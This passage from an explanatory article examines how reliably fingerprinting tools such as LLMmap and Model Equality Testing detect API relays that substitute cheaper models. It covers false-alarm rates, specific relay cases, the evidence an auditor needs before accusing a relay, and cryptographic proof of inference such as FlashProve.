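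The two studies don't really conflict on Model Equality Testing. The test flagged only 1 of 16 honest endpoints without a wrapper, and an error rate of 4.67% would produce at least one flag in 16 about half the time. The 29 false alarms came from endpoints whose temperature or prompts differed from the reference's. The 4.67% is about what a valid test at the 5% level should give under matched conditions, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues ran the test correctly. It doesn't measure how often the test flags an honest relay with its own system prompt.

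The disagreement about LLMmap is unlikely to be due to chance. If LLMmap's false-alarm rate were 3% for every model, it would flag five or more of 16 honest endpoints less than once in 10,000 trials. Both studies applied the nearest-entry rule, so a difference in decision rule can't explain the disagreement either.

One possible reason is the choice of models. The 3% comes from repeated decisions about only three honest models, which are too few to show whether LLMmap confuses some models with their siblings often and others almost never. The 16 models in the other study included three sizes of Qwen3.5 and three GLM models.

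How models were added to LLMmap may also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe the 18 models they added as trained, which suggests that they retrained LLMmap's network on them. Fang and colleagues added 16 entries without retraining the released network. In its original tests, LLMmap was less accurate on models added after its network was trained.

The amount of data may also have differed. Fang and colleagues identified each endpoint from eight replies, at temperature 0 and without a system prompt. Zhang and colleagues report average distances from repeated runs of their relay audit, and they recommend at least 24 queries. Averaging would remove some random errors, but not consistent confusion between sibling models. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters. Running both versions of LLMmap on the same endpoints would be a good start.

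The interpretation of the relay audit depends on the false-alarm rate. At 3%, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one flag on average. At 31%, they would produce seven or eight on average, with about a 10% chance of 11 or more. The higher rate is probably too pessimistic for this audit, because LLMmap correctly matched all eight official endpoints, which would happen only about 5% of the time at that rate.

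### Did GLM-4-9B answer in place of GPT-5?

*Real Money, Fake Models* reports that relays A and E both sold access to a model as GPT-5, but LLMmap matched their replies to GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu AI. The official GPT-5 endpoint was at a distance of 13.1 from LLMmap's GPT-5 entry. The relays were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM-4-9B entry, which was the nearest, so they were even farther from the GPT-5 entry.

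These distances are good evidence that the two relays didn't behave like the official GPT-5 endpoint, but much weaker evidence that GLM-4-9B was answering. LLMmap had only 60 possible matches, and the published results list one for every endpoint, so an unlisted model would also have been given one of those names. Both relays were matched to GLM-4-9B, which suggests that they had something in common, but two copies of the same unlisted model could easily produce that result too.

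The validation doesn't settle the question, because it tested only models that were in the database. It shows that LLMmap usually recognises GLM-4-9B when the endpoint is running it. An auditor also needs to know how often LLMmap returns "GLM-4-9B" for other models, including models outside its database. It would also help to know how far a genuine GLM-4-9B endpoint lies from its own entry. The relays are plausible matches if that distance is around 21, but poor ones if it is around 13.

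Zhang and colleagues also report that Model Equality Testing rejected both relays on AIME and GPQA. This confirms that the relays' replies differed from the official ones, but doesn't indicate that GLM produced them. The test also rejected relay H's GPT-5 on GPQA, although LLMmap had recognised that endpoint as GPT-5.

The second kind of evidence, accuracy on AIME, counts against the substitute being GLM-4-9B. The two relays scored only 2.2 and 7.8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, or two and seven fewer correct answers out of 90 (30 problems, each run three times). GPT-5 solves most AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, got only 3 of the 90 right in the same study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is much smaller than expected from a swap to a 9-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard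 tasks, but GLM-4-9B is unlikely to keep up with GPT-5 on competition mathematics.

GLM-4-9B therefore almost certainly didn't answer most of the maths questions. The relays may have served another strong model that wasn't in the database, or GPT-5 with different settings. They may also have sent LLMmap's short queries to a cheap model and the maths questions to a better one. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

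The case against relay H's GPT-4o mini is stronger. LLMmap matched it to Qwen2.5-7B at a distance of 17.4, closer than the official GPT-4o mini was to its own entry (20.0). Model Equality Testing rejected the relay on both benchmarks. The relay's accuracy also fell sharply on AIME, as it would if the relay had substituted Qwen, since Qwen scored 3.3% there and the official GPT-4o mini scored 14.4%.

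### From a flag to an accusation

A flag doesn't establish who changed the model or whether anyone meant to deceive. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a relay sells one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they state that the term implies nothing about the operator's intent. The term is unfortunate, because it also covers an honest relay whose model LLMmap mistakes for a sibling. A relay that buys from dozens of suppliers may not know that one of them has swapped the model. Many relays also run on software that automatically retries failed requests, possibly through another supplier.

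Zhang and colleagues recommend that customers avoid a relay endpoint if it fails any one of four checks: LLMmap, Model Equality Testing, the stability of its accuracy and response times, and the operator's legal registration. This rule suits a cautious buyer but would be a poor basis for an accusation, because each added check gives an honest relay another chance to fail. When Zhang and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence from their own audit, 20 of the 24 endpoints had at least one warning sign.

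Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many of the flags when most relays are honest, so an auditor needs more before accusing anyone:

1. An honest control under the same conditions. The auditor should query the official endpoint with the same prompts and settings on the same day. A second trusted host is useful too, because it shows how much honest deployments differ.
2. Repeated tests. A flag on several days is less likely to come from a temporary fault. Fang and colleagues tested the Claude endpoints with the largest mismatches in three separate rounds, but their other results came from a single round.
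3. Fresh questions. A relay can't look these up in a published set, and they reveal whether a flag depends on the peculiarities of one set.
4. A second method with different weaknesses. A hidden system prompt can set off both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding a factual test such as KBF would help.
5. The provider's logs. These could show which supplier received each request, and the model's maker could check whether its own servers produced the reply. To make that possible, the auditor should keep every reply with its time, token count and request identifier.

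The relay should also have a chance to respond. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the relays during their study because a warning might have changed the endpoints' behaviour. That is sensible while collecting data, but an auditor could ask for an explanation afterwards, before naming the relay. The published results of both relay audits omit the relays' names.

### Proof of inference

A dishonest provider can try to make a cheaper model imitate the fingerprint of the advertised one, so even a careful audit can't prove which model an endpoint is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system intended to replace judgements about a model's behaviour with a mathematical check.

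The provider first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights W. This is a short string computed from the weights, and the provider can't later find different weights that fit it. With each reply, the provider then supplies a proof that the committed model produced it. In simplified form, the proof shows that the provider knows weights W for which:

Commit(W) = C and Run(W, x, r) = y

Here x is the model's full input, r is the random seed used for sampling, and y is the reply. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that the customer can check quickly without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

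A valid proof is much stronger evidence than a fingerprint. It covers a single reply, and a related model with similar outputs can't pass because its weights don't match the commitment. If the customer can see the whole input x, the provider also can't secretly add a system prompt. Differences in wording between honest hosts don't affect the result, because the customer checks the calculation instead of comparing styles.

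The proof requires the provider's cooperation, so a customer can't get one from an unwilling relay. Someone the customer trusts must also confirm that the commitment C belongs to the advertised model. Otherwise a provider could commit to a cheap model, call it GPT-5 and produce valid proofs. For a closed model, the maker would have to publish the commitment and generate the proofs, and the relay would pass them on with the replies.

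The other obstacle is the amount of computation that proofs of inference require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposes a lighter kind of proof. FlashProve, which is still a prototype, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

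Spot checks would reduce the cost. If a proof costs 70 to 95 times as much as an ordinary reply, proving a random 1% of replies would raise the total cost by roughly 70% to 95%. If a relay swapped the model on 10% of requests, a customer who checked 30 random replies would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that the relay couldn't prove. This works only if the provider has to fix its replies before learning which ones the customer will check.

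In their study of model substitution, Cai and colleagues evaluated another approach, trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it is running. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker and the security of the hardware.
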